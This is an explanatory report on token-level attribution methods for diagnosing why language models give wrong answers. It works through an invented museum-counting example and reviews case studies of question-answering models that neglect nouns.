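# Explaining a language model's wrong answers by token-level causal attribution

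## What an attribution map of a wrong answer is meant to show

A large language model is a neural network that continues a prompt by computing which piece of text is likely to come next. When its answer is wrong, researchers and developers can look for the reason in the words of the prompt by using a token attribution method. This gives each word or word-piece of the input a number for how much it pushed the model towards its output. An attribution map, also called a heat map, is the input text coloured by those numbers. On a wrong answer, the map often seems to show the fault immediately, with strong colour on words that hardly matter and almost none on the word that the correct answer depends on.

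### From the prompt to the first wrong token

Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit has no absolute scale (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, which is e raised to that difference.

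The software generates a long answer by repeating this step. It picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each token therefore depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model produced, so an early mistake can make the rest of the answer wrong.

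The analysis of an error starts from a target token. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, a study of model failures on standard tests, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define this as the earliest generated token at which the answer leaves a correct course. They pair it with a contrast token, a better token for the same position, which they accept only if substituting it brings the answer back on course. Locating the target token takes some judgement. Four language models independently proposed candidates, and human annotators checked the cases on which at least two of the models agreed. Some errors have no such token, and Tan and colleagues leave mistakes that build up over several reasoning steps to future work.

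The rest of this explanation uses an invented example. The prompt is "The museum lent the school four paintings, two clocks and nine coins. How many clocks did the museum lend?" The model answers, "The museum lent nine clocks." The first wrong token is "nine", so that is the target token, and the correct token, "two", is the contrast token. If their logits are 7.5 and 6.0, the logit difference is 1.5, and the model rates "nine" about 4.5 times as probable as "two" (e^1.5 ≈ 4.5). Tan and colleagues require a difference above 1, or odds of about 2.7 to 1, partly because rounding in low-precision arithmetic can shift the difference by up to about 0.5. A smaller difference may not reflect a real preference.

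### Reading the colours

The attribution method now scores each prompt token for its contribution to the logit difference of 1.5. Explaining this difference, instead of the logit of "nine" alone, removes much that is irrelevant. For example, the words "How many" make a number likely, but they favour "nine" and "two" about equally, so they contribute little to the difference. Ferrando and colleagues describe this as contrastive attribution, which explains why the model predicts one token instead of a particular alternative.

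A map of the museum prompt might look like this, with invented scores:

| Token in the prompt | Attribution | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| "nine" | +1.0 | deep red |
| "coins" | +0.6 | red |
| "school" | +0.3 | pale red |
| "How many" | 0.0 | white |
| "clocks" (in the question) | −0.1 | almost white |
| "two" | −0.3 | pale blue |

The colours follow the convention of Tan and colleagues, in which red tokens support the wrong target token and blue tokens support the contrast token. Tan and colleagues scale the colours to the largest score in the prompt, so readers can use depth of colour to compare tokens within one map, but not reliably across maps. They leave out special tokens, such as the marker that opens the text, because these often get very large scores whatever the prompt is about.

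In the map, "clocks" is almost white and "coins" is red. A reader who knows the right answer expects "clocks" to be deep blue, because that word makes "two" right and "nine" wrong, while "coins" has no bearing on the question. The reader concludes that the model ignored "clocks". This report uses "misattention" to mean this pattern of high attribution on unimportant tokens and low attribution on key tokens.

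Real maps can be read the same way. In one case from Tan and colleagues, the prompt asks for a travel itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style and forbids commas. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, begins "In the land of thy golden halls" and then ranks a comma above the word "and". The word "commas" in the instruction has no blue on this model's map, but is clearly blue on the larger Qwen3-4B's map for the same text. Tan and colleagues classify the small model's error as "underweight relevant tokens".

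### Three claims in one diagnosis

"It ignored the noun" combines three claims: that "nine" and "coins" influenced the output, that "clocks" had too little influence although the correct answer depended on it, and that this lack of influence caused the error. Each claim can be tested, but not all with the same experiment.

The most modest claim is that a token influenced the output, meaning only that changing the token changes the output. If replacing "nine coins" with "six coins" in the prompt makes the model answer "six clocks", the number in the prompt influenced the number in the answer. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so it would produce a map for a correct answer too.

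Calling something neglect means comparing what the model used with what the task required, which is a standard from outside the model. The obvious test here is to change the noun in the question from "clocks" to "paintings". A competent reader would switch from "two" to "four". A model that still answers "nine" is not using the noun to choose the number. This is better evidence of neglect than a low score on the map, which can have other causes. But the finding applies only to the choice of number. The model may well have taken the word "clocks" at the end of its answer from the question, so a noun that had little effect on one token can matter a good deal for the next.

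An even stronger claim, about cause, is that the model would have answered "two" if it had given the noun enough weight. This can be false even when the model did neglect the noun. If the model cannot reliably pair the numbers in a list with their nouns and falls back on the last number, more weight on "clocks" would not change the answer. Deleting the noun doesn't test the claim, because deletion removes what little use the model made of the noun, and the claim is about the effect of greater use. A test has to strengthen the noun's role, in the prompt or inside the model, while keeping everything else the same, and check whether the model answers "two". Comparing Qwen3-0.6B with Qwen3-4B gives only suggestive evidence, because the two models differ in many ways besides the weight they give to "commas".

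It is easy to go from saying that a token influenced a wrong answer to saying how to fix the model. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, does this with the sentence "The key to the cabinets are", in which the model should have produced "is". It says that if attribution is high on "cabinets", the model is attending to the wrong noun, and the remedy is to strengthen its tracking of the subject. Yet the same page warns that high attribution does not prove a token necessary, and it asks students to check by intervening. For example, if "France" scores highly in a question about a capital, students can replace it with "Italy" and see whether the answer becomes "Rome".

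The word "key" is also somewhat suspect. The reader decides that "clocks" is a token the model needed, usually already knowing the right answer; the calculation does not identify it as one. Few people would object to that choice in the museum prompt, although "two" is just as indispensable and "clocks" occurs twice. The choice is much less obvious in the records of multi-step computer tasks that Tan and colleagues also examine, which average more than 12,000 tokens. They analysed their maps by hand, and two of the researchers independently verified the findings. Their agreement is a reason to think the judgement is not idiosyncratic, but it does not establish that the model had to use those tokens to get the answer right.

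### Attention weights are a different quantity

Misattention refers to attributions, though the name is easily confused with attention weights. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, small units that gather information from earlier positions in the text. For each position, a head computes weights for that position and every earlier one. The weights add up to 1, and the head uses them to mix the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent those positions. A map of these weights over the prompt can easily be mistaken for an explanation.

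There are several reasons not to treat attention weights as an attribution map. Ferrando and colleagues note that a weight leaves out the size of the vector it multiplies. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 1 contributes less than a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 5. Each layer also mixes the positions further, so by the later layers the vector at "clocks" holds information from other words too. Finally, attention weights are never negative, so they don't show whether a token pushed the model towards "nine" or towards "two", which is what someone examining the error wants to know.

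In 2019, researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mostly using LSTMs, an older type of network, with a single attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights frequently did not correlate with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that very different sets of weights could yield equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first finding but disputed what the second showed. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, detached from the trained network that computes them, and that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. When they trained whole models to produce different weights, they succeeded, but the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's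 had. These new weights were also clearly worse than the originals at guiding a simpler classifier on three of four datasets. Together, the papers suggest that attention weights carry some information about what matters in a text but should not be read directly as importance scores.

Later work has calibrated that information. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show that some attention heads are more useful for attribution than others. They asked a model for the shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head put high weights on the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others put them on seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Because averaging over all heads is unreliable, they learn a coefficient for each head by ablation, removing random parts of the input and measuring the effect on the output. The resulting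 scores perform as well as those from methods that need many ablations for every new text, and take much less computation. But the weights become attributions only through the ablations used to learn the coefficients. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) reviews both sides of the 2019 dispute and defends attention as a partial explanation, then tests its own attention scores by deleting the top-scoring sentences and checking how the predictions change.

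### What "causal" means here

An attribution is causal here if it estimates what would happen to the output if the token were changed or removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define tokens as influential if removing them would substantially affect what the model generates. A causal claim is incomplete unless it specifies the change. Deleting "clocks" from the museum question leaves "How many did the museum lend?", to which "fifteen" is a sensible answer. Replacing "clocks" with "coins" makes "nine" correct. Because each edit produces a different question, a single score for "clocks" cannot summarise the effects of them all.

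The label also covers methods that never edit the prompt. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) call the scores in *Jacobian Scopes* causal attributions, and compute them from the effect of very small changes to the numbers that represent a token. They acknowledge that these scores are local estimates, based on a straight-line approximation of the network, and closer to other gradient methods than to explicit interventions. The scores predict what an edit would do, but the prediction may be inaccurate for an edit as large as swapping a whole word. Neither kind of method shows how training led to a wrong answer. Changing the prompt can reveal that a model tends to copy the last number in a list, for example, but not how it acquired that habit.

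Evidence on the three claims comes from case studies of wrong answers, including some in which the model did use the key tokens, and from experiments that ablate the tokens a map highlights. Mathematical results limit what any map can establish. Studies of human readers and of attempted repairs test whether the maps are useful in practice.

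## How attribution scores are computed

An attribution method turns one number that the model computes into a score for every token in the prompt. For the museum question, that number is 1.5, the logit of "nine" minus the logit of "two". Methods compute the scores differently, so the choice of method can determine whether a reader concludes that the model used a noun or ignored it.

### Choosing the number to explain

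Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three existing methods to explain a difference between two tokens. They call the tokens the target and the foil; the foil is the contrast token. For a prompt x, the number to explain is

D(x) = (logit of the target token) − (logit of the contrast token)

Their example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". A method that explains the score of "barking" alone usually gives the highest attribution to "from", the word just before the prediction. "From" rules out verbs without "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit after it equally well. Explaining why the model preferred "barking" to "crying" highlights "dog", while explaining why it preferred "barking" to "walking" highlights "stop". The attribution map therefore depends on the contrast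 token as well as on the error. In the museum example, comparing "nine" with "four" would address a different question from comparing it with "two".

As on the museum map, a positive score supports the wrong answer and a negative score the right one, so a key noun that supports the right answer, as it should, scores clearly below zero. D is the same whether it is computed from logits or log-probabilities, because the sum in the softmax cancels out. For many methods, the score for D equals the score for "nine" minus the score for "two". This fails for methods that measure the length of a vector, because the difference between two vectors of length 3 can have any length from 0 to 6. For these methods, the vectors have to be subtracted before the length is measured.

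### Removing one token

Ablation is the most direct method. It takes a token out, runs the model again and records how much D changes:

Sᵢ = D(x) − D(x without token i)

Yin and Neubig remove a token by replacing its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input, with zeros. Deleting the token from the text or replacing it with a neutral one can give different scores. Scoring a prompt of n tokens takes n + 1 forward passes (runs of the model from prompt to logits), one for the original prompt and one for each token's removal.

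Repeated wording can mislead this method. Suppose that the museum prompt ends with an extra sentence, "Give only the number of clocks", and that the model's logit difference follows a simple invented formula:

D = 2w − min(1, k + r)

Here w stands for the misleading word "nine", k for "clocks" in the question and r for "clocks" in the added sentence. Each is 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is absent. Because min takes the smaller of its two arguments, one mention of "clocks" lowers D by 1 and a second mention lowers it no further. With all three tokens present, D = 2 − 1 = 1 and the model answers "nine".

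Removing "nine" takes D from 1 to −1, so it scores +2. Removing k alone leaves D = 2 − min(1, 1) = 1, so k scores 0, and so does r for the same reason. A map of these scores shows "nine" in deep red and both nouns in white, which is the pattern of misattention. But removing both nouns together raises D to 2, so the model does use the noun, and either mention alone has the full effect on D.

Ablating tokens in random groups avoids the problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the general technique, surrogate modelling. It removes random subsets of the prompt, records the model's output each time, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the output based on which tokens remain. The weights are the scores. In the museum formula, the presence of k lowers D by 1 when r is missing and makes no difference otherwise. If each token has an even chance of removal, r is missing from half of the prompts,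 so a fit with a constant term gives k a score of −0.5.

The drawback of ablation is that it needs a new set of forward passes for each text. AT2, an attention-based method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, avoids this by doing its ablations once, on training examples.

### Gradients

A gradient estimates the effect of changing a token without rerunning the model for each token. For each number in the token's embedding, it gives the rate at which D would change if that number rose slightly. A backward pass, which works from the logits back to the prompt, computes the gradients for all tokens at once. The whole map requires one forward and one backward pass, although each pass takes longer on a longer prompt.

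There are two common ways to turn a token's gradient gᵢ into a single score. The gradient norm adds up the absolute values of its entries:

Sᵢ = ‖gᵢ‖₁

This shows how sensitive D is to the token but has no sign, so it can't distinguish a token that supports "nine" from one that supports "two". Gradient × input multiplies each entry by the matching number in the embedding xᵢ and adds the products:

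Sᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ

This score can be positive or negative. If D changed linearly as the embedding shrank to zero, gradient × input would equal the ablation score exactly. Gradient × input therefore estimates the effect of zeroing the embedding with little compute, but the estimate is inaccurate where D changes nonlinearly.

The museum formula is nonlinear because it caps k + r at 1. With both nouns present, k + r = 2, so a slight change to k or r has no effect and both gradients are 0. Gradient × input therefore gives +2 to w and 0 to each noun. These scores add up to 2, but D, the value they are supposed to explain, is only 1.

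Ablation also gave k a score of 0, but that was because the second mention of the noun makes up for the first when the first is removed. The gradient is 0 because D is flat at that point, which can happen without any repetition. For example, if the noun occurred once and D were 2w − min(1, 3k), removing the noun would raise D by 1, but the gradient with respect to k would still be 0.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats this as a basic defect of gradients. Its example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. This function equals min(1, x), the cap in the museum formula. As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1 but levels off at x = 1, so the gradient at 2 is 0. The paper proposes a condition called sensitivity, which requires a feature to have a nonzero score if an input and a baseline differ only in that feature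 and their outputs differ.

### Integrated Gradients

Their own method, Integrated Gradients, meets this condition by collecting gradients over a whole range of inputs. It starts from a baseline x′, an input meant to carry no information. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend embeddings made entirely of zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real prompt, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

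IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂D(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the prompt. Applying the formula to each number in a token's embedding and adding the results gives the token's score. In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points approximates the integral.

In the museum formula, w, k and r all equal α at each point of the line. The sum k + r is then 2α, which reaches the cap at α = 0.5. The gradients for k and r are each −1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so each averages −0.5. The gradient for w is 2 along the whole line. The scores for w, k and r are therefore +2, −0.5 and −0.5, and they add up to 1, the difference in D between the prompt and the baseline.

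That sum is no coincidence. Sundararajan and colleagues call the property completeness and derive it from the fundamental theorem of calculus:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = D(x) − D(x′)

The baseline term matters when explaining a wrong answer. If the model already favoured "nine" by 0.4 on an all-zero museum prompt, the scores would add up to 1.1 instead of 1.5. The model would have the other 0.4 of preference without any information from the prompt, so no token on the map would account for it.

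k and r get equal scores because the path is a straight line. A path that restores k first and then r also runs from the baseline to the prompt, but it gives k the full −1 and r nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. That is a good reason to prefer it, but the scores still depend on the baseline. If the baseline lacks only the first mention of "clocks", D is constant along the path and k scores 0, as it did under ablation.

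Another option is to average over several paths. The Shapley–Shubik method, borrowed from economics, does this by adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging the effect of each. It too gives k and r −0.5 each. But the two methods can disagree, even when the function is completely known. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zeros and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, Integrated Gradients gives the whole output to x₁, which is the smaller of the two all along the path from the baseline, while Shapley–Shubik gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who present this example, acknowledge that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

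Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass. They advise developers to check that the scores add up to roughly the right total and to use more points if they don't. This check catches arithmetic errors but can't show whether the baseline was a sensible choice. They concede that an all-zero text baseline is not a valid input, but defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

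### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides D itself among the parts of the network. It starts with the whole of D at the output and works backward, and at each layer every neuron passes its share, called its relevance, to the neurons that fed it. A neuron j in a linear layer computes zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢWᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where the aᵢ are its inputs, the Wᵢⱼ are weights and bⱼ is a constant called the bias. The basic rule gives each input relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

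Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢWᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)] Rⱼ

The small number ε, which takes the sign of zⱼ, prevents division by zero. If two inputs contributed +3 and −1 to a neuron whose relevance is 1, they receive relevances of 1.5 and −0.5. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what the biases and ε absorb. A function with a single input and a single output, such as ReLU, passes its relevance back unchanged.

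Transformers need further rules because an attention head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the prompt. The value vectors carry the content of each position. To get the weights, the head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from every position it can attend to, then applies a softmax. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that one family of rules holds the attention weights fixed and sends relevance only through the values. AttnLRP also sends relevance through the softmax and the query-key product.

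This distinction matters for neglected nouns. Suppose a model finds the right number by using "clocks" in the question to direct its attention to "two" in the list. "Clocks" then affects the attention weights, while the value vector that reaches the answer comes from "two". Rules that hold the weights fixed don't measure this effect, so "clocks" could look white on the map even though the model used it as the question requires.

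Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, handle the product by splitting its relevance equally, with half going to the attention weight and half to the value. To carry the first half back through the softmax, they use

Rᵢ = sᵢₙ,ᵢ × (R′ᵢ − pᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

where sᵢₙ,ᵢ is a raw attention score before the softmax, pᵢ is the resulting weight and R′ᵢ is that weight's relevance. From there the relevance continues to the queries and keys, and so to words that steer attention. The softmax rule doesn't preserve the total. A softmax over N zeros still produces weights of 1/N, so part of its output comes from no input at all, and Achtibat and colleagues treat this part as a hidden bias. AttnLRP scores therefore need not add up exactly to D.

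Transformers also rescale vectors between steps by dividing them by a measure of their size. An ordinary linear approximation of that division would lose nearly all the relevance to the bias term, so AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes such steps as a tradeoff for dividing up the logit itself. Gradients don't need these simplifications, but they explain how the logit would respond to a slight change, not its value.

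Tan and colleagues, who use AttnLRP in their study of model failures, add the relevance over all the numbers in an embedding to get one score per token. Positive and negative relevance can cancel in this sum, so a token whose embedding has relevance of +5 in some places and −5 in others comes out white, just like a token with no relevance anywhere.

AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward pass. Gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing intermediate results, adds a second forward pass. Arras and colleagues show that the method is gradient × input with altered derivatives. For example, their program computes half of a product ab normally and treats the other half as a constant. This keeps the output the same but halves the gradient, which reproduces the equal split between a and b. Their version ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

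Sundararajan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that LRP can give different scores for two networks whose outputs are identical for every input. In the museum formula, for example, if one unit adds k and r and caps the sum at 1, LRP passes a relevance of −1 back through the cap and splits it into −0.5 for each noun. But a network can also compute the cap as 1 − ReLU(1 − k − r). With both nouns present, the ReLU outputs 0 and the whole value comes from the constant 1, so LRP gives both nouns 0.

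Sundararajan and colleagues consider this undesirable because training could arrive at either network for incidental reasons. LRP can be defended if the question concerns the network's internal workings, because it is supposed to describe the calculation a particular network performs, and these two networks calculate differently. That defence is much weaker if the question is whether the model would answer differently without the noun, because the two networks agree completely on that.

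### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues return to gradients but let the researcher choose which aspect of the output to explain. The last layer of a transformer produces a vector y, and the model obtains each token's logit by multiplying y with a vector for that token, stored in its output matrix U. The Jacobian Jₜ is a table of the derivatives of y with respect to the embedding of prompt token t. Computing all of it would take one backward pass for every number in y. Liu and colleagues instead choose a direction v and compute

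Influenceₜ = ‖vᵀJₜ‖₂

where the norm is the ordinary length of a vector. For a very small change of fixed size to the embedding, the score is proportional to the furthest that y can move in the direction v. One backward pass from the product v · y gives the scores for all tokens. On one example, a forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027 seconds, because the program needed derivatives only for the prompt and not for the model's parameters.

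Semantic Scope sets v to the target token's output vector, so it measures how sensitive that token's logit is to each word. This score is also a gradient norm, but with a different measure of length. Liu and colleagues used it on a sentence from which LLaMA-3.2 could predict a person's politics, and it attributed "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South". Their framework allows v to be any direction, so setting it to the output vector of "nine" minus that of "two" would give a contrastive version.

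Fisher Scope looks for words that affect the whole set of next-token probabilities. If p lists those probabilities, the matrix

F = Uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)U

measures how strongly they respond to small movements of y, and v is the direction of greatest response. Liu and colleagues recommend it where several continuations are acceptable, as in a passage of Dante's *Inferno* that the model could translate in several ways. When only two tokens have any appreciable probability, F reduces to a multiple of the product of their difference vector with itself. Fisher Scope then ranks the prompt tokens exactly as the contrastive version would. With more candidates the two can diverge, and Fisher Scope may pick out words that affect a choice unrelated to the error.

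Temperature Scope sets v to the direction of y and measures influence on the length of y. A longer y spreads the logits apart and concentrates the probability on fewer tokens, so the scores show which words affect the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues designed the method for sequences of numbers, where the predicted probabilities form a roughly bell-shaped curve whose variance is inversely proportional to the length of y.

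Fisher and Temperature Scope don't use a target token, yet in Liu and colleagues' deletion tests they usually did at least as well as methods that do. The lack of a sign is a bigger drawback for diagnosing an error. All three scores are lengths, so they can show that "coins" mattered but not whether it favoured "nine". In the museum formula, the contrastive version gives w a score of 2 and both nouns 0, the same scores as the gradient norm.

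### What a score of zero can mean

The table lists the costs, along with the scores for the museum formula. The two mentions of the noun, k and r, always receive the same score here, so the last column gives that score once.

| Method | Passes for a prompt of n tokens | "nine" | Each "clocks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation of one token | n + 1 forward | +2 | 0 |
| Ablation of random groups | 1 forward per group | +2 | −0.5 |
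| Gradient norm | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | +2 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | usually 20–300 forward and as many backward | +2 | −0.5 |
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | +2 | −0.5 or 0 |
| Jacobian Scope, contrastive direction | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 | 0 |

For long prompts, the amount of computation required limits the choice of attribution method. For the computer-task records in Tan and colleagues' study, ablating every token would take more than 12,000 forward passes per map on average, while AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward pass.

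More elaborate methods don't necessarily resolve the disagreement over "clocks". *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a measure of how information flows through attention by a weighted sum of two terms: the curvature of the target's log-probability and the change in the model's predictions when the token is masked. It includes curvature because a gradient can be zero where a larger change would still matter. But if the museum formula alone determined the probabilities, D would be flat around k and masking k would change nothing, so both terms and the score would be zero.

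A reader would probably conclude from the ablation map or the gradient map that the model neglected the noun. The Integrated Gradients map would suggest that the model used it, which is correct, as removing both mentions confirms. The score of −0.5 is one mention's share of their joint effect, but a reader could mistake it for the effect of deleting that mention alone, which is zero.

The ablation score is also correct, but it shows only that this mention of "clocks" makes no difference while the other remains. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model ignored what the question asked for. A developer can guard against this mistake by removing all mentions of the noun together.

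The mistaken diagnosis would also suggest the wrong fix. A developer who thought the model had overlooked "clocks" might repeat the word a third time, but the noun's effect has already reached its cap and "nine" still outweighs it, so D would stay at 1 and the answer would still be "nine".

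## Early case studies: question-answering models that ignored nouns

Researchers can test an attribution map by changing words in the question. Changing a word with a high score should affect the model's answer, while changing one with a score near zero should not. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) applied this test to three question-answering models. They computed attribution maps, looked for words with surprisingly high or low scores, and then edited the questions to see whether the models behaved as the maps implied. They concluded that all three models ignored important parts of the question, often nouns.

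The models answered questions about pictures, tables and passages of text, and each could do only its own task. Mudrakarta and colleagues computed the maps with Integrated Gradients, using an empty question with the same picture, table or passage as the baseline, so the scores divide up only what the words of the question contributed. They used no contrast token, so a word that only settles the type of answer can score highly. For the picture model, they also left out every question that got the same answer when they emptied it, because the scores mean little when the prompt and the baseline lead to the same prediction.

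### Questions about pictures

The model for questions about pictures, which Kazemi and Elqursh published in 2017, chooses its answers from the 3,000 most common ones in its training data. It got 61.1% of the test questions right, while the best system at the time got 66.7%.

One of the photographs shows a building, with the question "How symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" The model correctly answers "very". Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", have high scores on the map, and "symmetrical" is not one of them. If the map is right, changing the adjective should not affect the answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced it with "spherical", and the model still answered "very", as it did to "How fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building?" In the slides for their talk, they also try "asymmetrical", with the same result. That edit is the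 most telling, because both versions make sense and should have opposite answers. Their variant with "big" is much weaker evidence, since "very" could be a fair answer to it.

The neglected word in this example is an adjective, while the noun "bricks" scored highly. The model answered the original question correctly, so the map doesn't explain an error, but it helped the researchers find other questions that the model gets wrong.

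To test nouns on a larger scale, Mudrakarta and colleagues took the questions the model had answered correctly and replaced the subject of each with a noun that consistently had low scores. "What is the man doing?" became "What is the tweet doing?" Averaged over ten such nouns, including "childhood", "copyrights" and "mornings", the model's answer stayed the same for 75.6% of the questions.

This is good evidence that the original subject often had little influence, but weaker evidence that the model ignores the subject. The photograph contains no tweet, so the new question has no correct answer, and a person who had to reply might also describe what the man is doing. A fairer test would substitute the name of something else in the picture, like the change from "clocks" to "paintings" in the museum prompt. The researchers also did not check whether the answer changed more often when the original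 subject had a high score, so the 75.6% figure is better evidence about the model than about the maps.

Mudrakarta and colleagues also measured how few words the model needed. They ranked words by how often each was among the top-scoring words in a question, deleted all but the highest-ranked words from every question, and recorded the accuracy as they kept more words. When "color" was the only word kept, the model retained more than half of its original accuracy.

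That result shows less than it may seem to. With no question at all, the model still got about 27% of the questions right from the picture alone, which is 44.3% of its original accuracy. Half of the original accuracy is about 30.5%, so "color" had to add only 3.5 percentage points to reach it. The gain could come only from questions that contained "color", since all the others were still empty. A competent reader also needs that word in a question like "What color is the flower?" The next words in the ranking, "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how", are better evidence for the diagnosis. Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that the model used such words to determine the type of answer and then chose a likely answer of that type from the picture.

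If so, adding generic words that suggest the wrong type of answer should lower the model's accuracy. They made three phrases from words the maps had marked as important and put them before each question. As controls, they used three phrases made of words the maps had not marked.

| Phrase before the question | Words important on the maps? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | Yes | 35.5% |
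| "in not many words" | Yes | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | Yes | 31.7% |
| "tell me" | No | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | No | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" | No | 49.8% |

If a question counts as right only when the model answers it correctly with each of the three phrases, accuracy falls to 19% for the phrases with important words and to 46.9% for the controls. The controls make this the most convincing experiment in the study. Any added phrase makes a question unusual, and even "answer this for me" lowers accuracy by 11 points, but "in not many words", which is also four words long, lowers it by almost 29.

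These are real errors caused by the influence of words like "many" and "what", since the model answers correctly again without the phrase. The experiment doesn't test whether giving more weight to the nouns would have prevented the errors, because the nouns are the same with and without the phrase.

Earlier work had reached a similar view of models that answer questions about images, without using maps. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) gave three models longer and longer opening parts of each question. With only the first half, the models already gave their final answer to 40% to 49% of the questions, depending on the model. Leaving out question words such as "what" changed the answers most often, and leaving out pronouns least often.

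Agrawal and colleagues also suggest why training would produce such models. People wrote the questions while looking at the photographs, so they asked "What covers the ground?" only when something such as snow covered it. A model that always answers "snow" to that question does well on such data without using the picture. Similarly, if most questions about a certain kind of picture have the same answer, a model can ignore a noun in the question and still be right, and neither training nor testing will penalise it.

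The words that can be removed without changing the model's answer vary from one question to the next. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, studied a model of the same design. They repeatedly deleted the least important word of a question, as measured by gradient × input, as long as the answer stayed the same. "What color is the flower?" shrank to "flower?", and even without the word "color" the model still answered "yellow", with a confidence of 0.82 instead of 0.83.

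Feng and colleagues attribute such results to overconfidence, which arises because training never teaches these models to be unsure about meaningless input. This is a problem for any test that uses nonsensical questions. The model's answer that bricks speak "very" fast may reveal little about how it handled the original, sensible question. The "asymmetrical" edit avoids this problem because the edited question still makes sense, but most of the cases counted in the 75.6% do not avoid it.

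### Questions from blind users

*Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (Halbe, 2020) applied the same procedure to VizWiz, a collection of photographs blind people took and questions they asked about them. Wrong answers matter more here because the person asking cannot check them against the picture.

Halbe considered VizWiz too small to measure the importance of generic words, so he made the maps with a model for ordinary picture questions instead of the models he was testing. The words "what", "many", "is", "this" and "how" consistently scored highly. He built phrases from them and tried these on two models trained on VizWiz, including Pythia, which had won the 2018 VizWiz challenge. Putting both "in not many words" and "what is the answer to" before the question reduced Pythia's accuracy from 53% to 38.2%, not far above the 35.4% it got with empty questions.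 In one example, "in not many words" comes before "what is the color of this fruit?", and the model answers "1". The map shows "many" as the word behind this answer.

Phrases found using one model's maps misled two other models, so the weakness probably comes from the kind of data or design that the models share. The experiment is weaker evidence that the maps are accurate, because Halbe didn't include control phrases made only of low-scoring words. Mudrakarta and colleagues had used "answer this for me" as a control, but it contains "this", which scored highly on Halbe's maps. Adding that phrase before the question lowered the second model's accuracy from 48.8% to 45.9%, while adding "in not many words" lowered it to 44.5%. This difference is too small to give much reason to think that the maps identified especially harmful words.

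Halbe also replaced words in the questions with low-scoring words that changed the meaning. Pythia then usually responded "unanswerable", whereas the picture model of 2018 had mostly kept its answer. Halbe takes this as a sign of robustness. He may be right, but Pythia also gave that response to 58% of the unaltered questions, and to 97% of those with the two phrases in front, which hardly changed the meaning. It seems to respond "unanswerable" to anything unfamiliar, so abandoning its answer when a noun changes doesn't establish that it had used the noun properly before.

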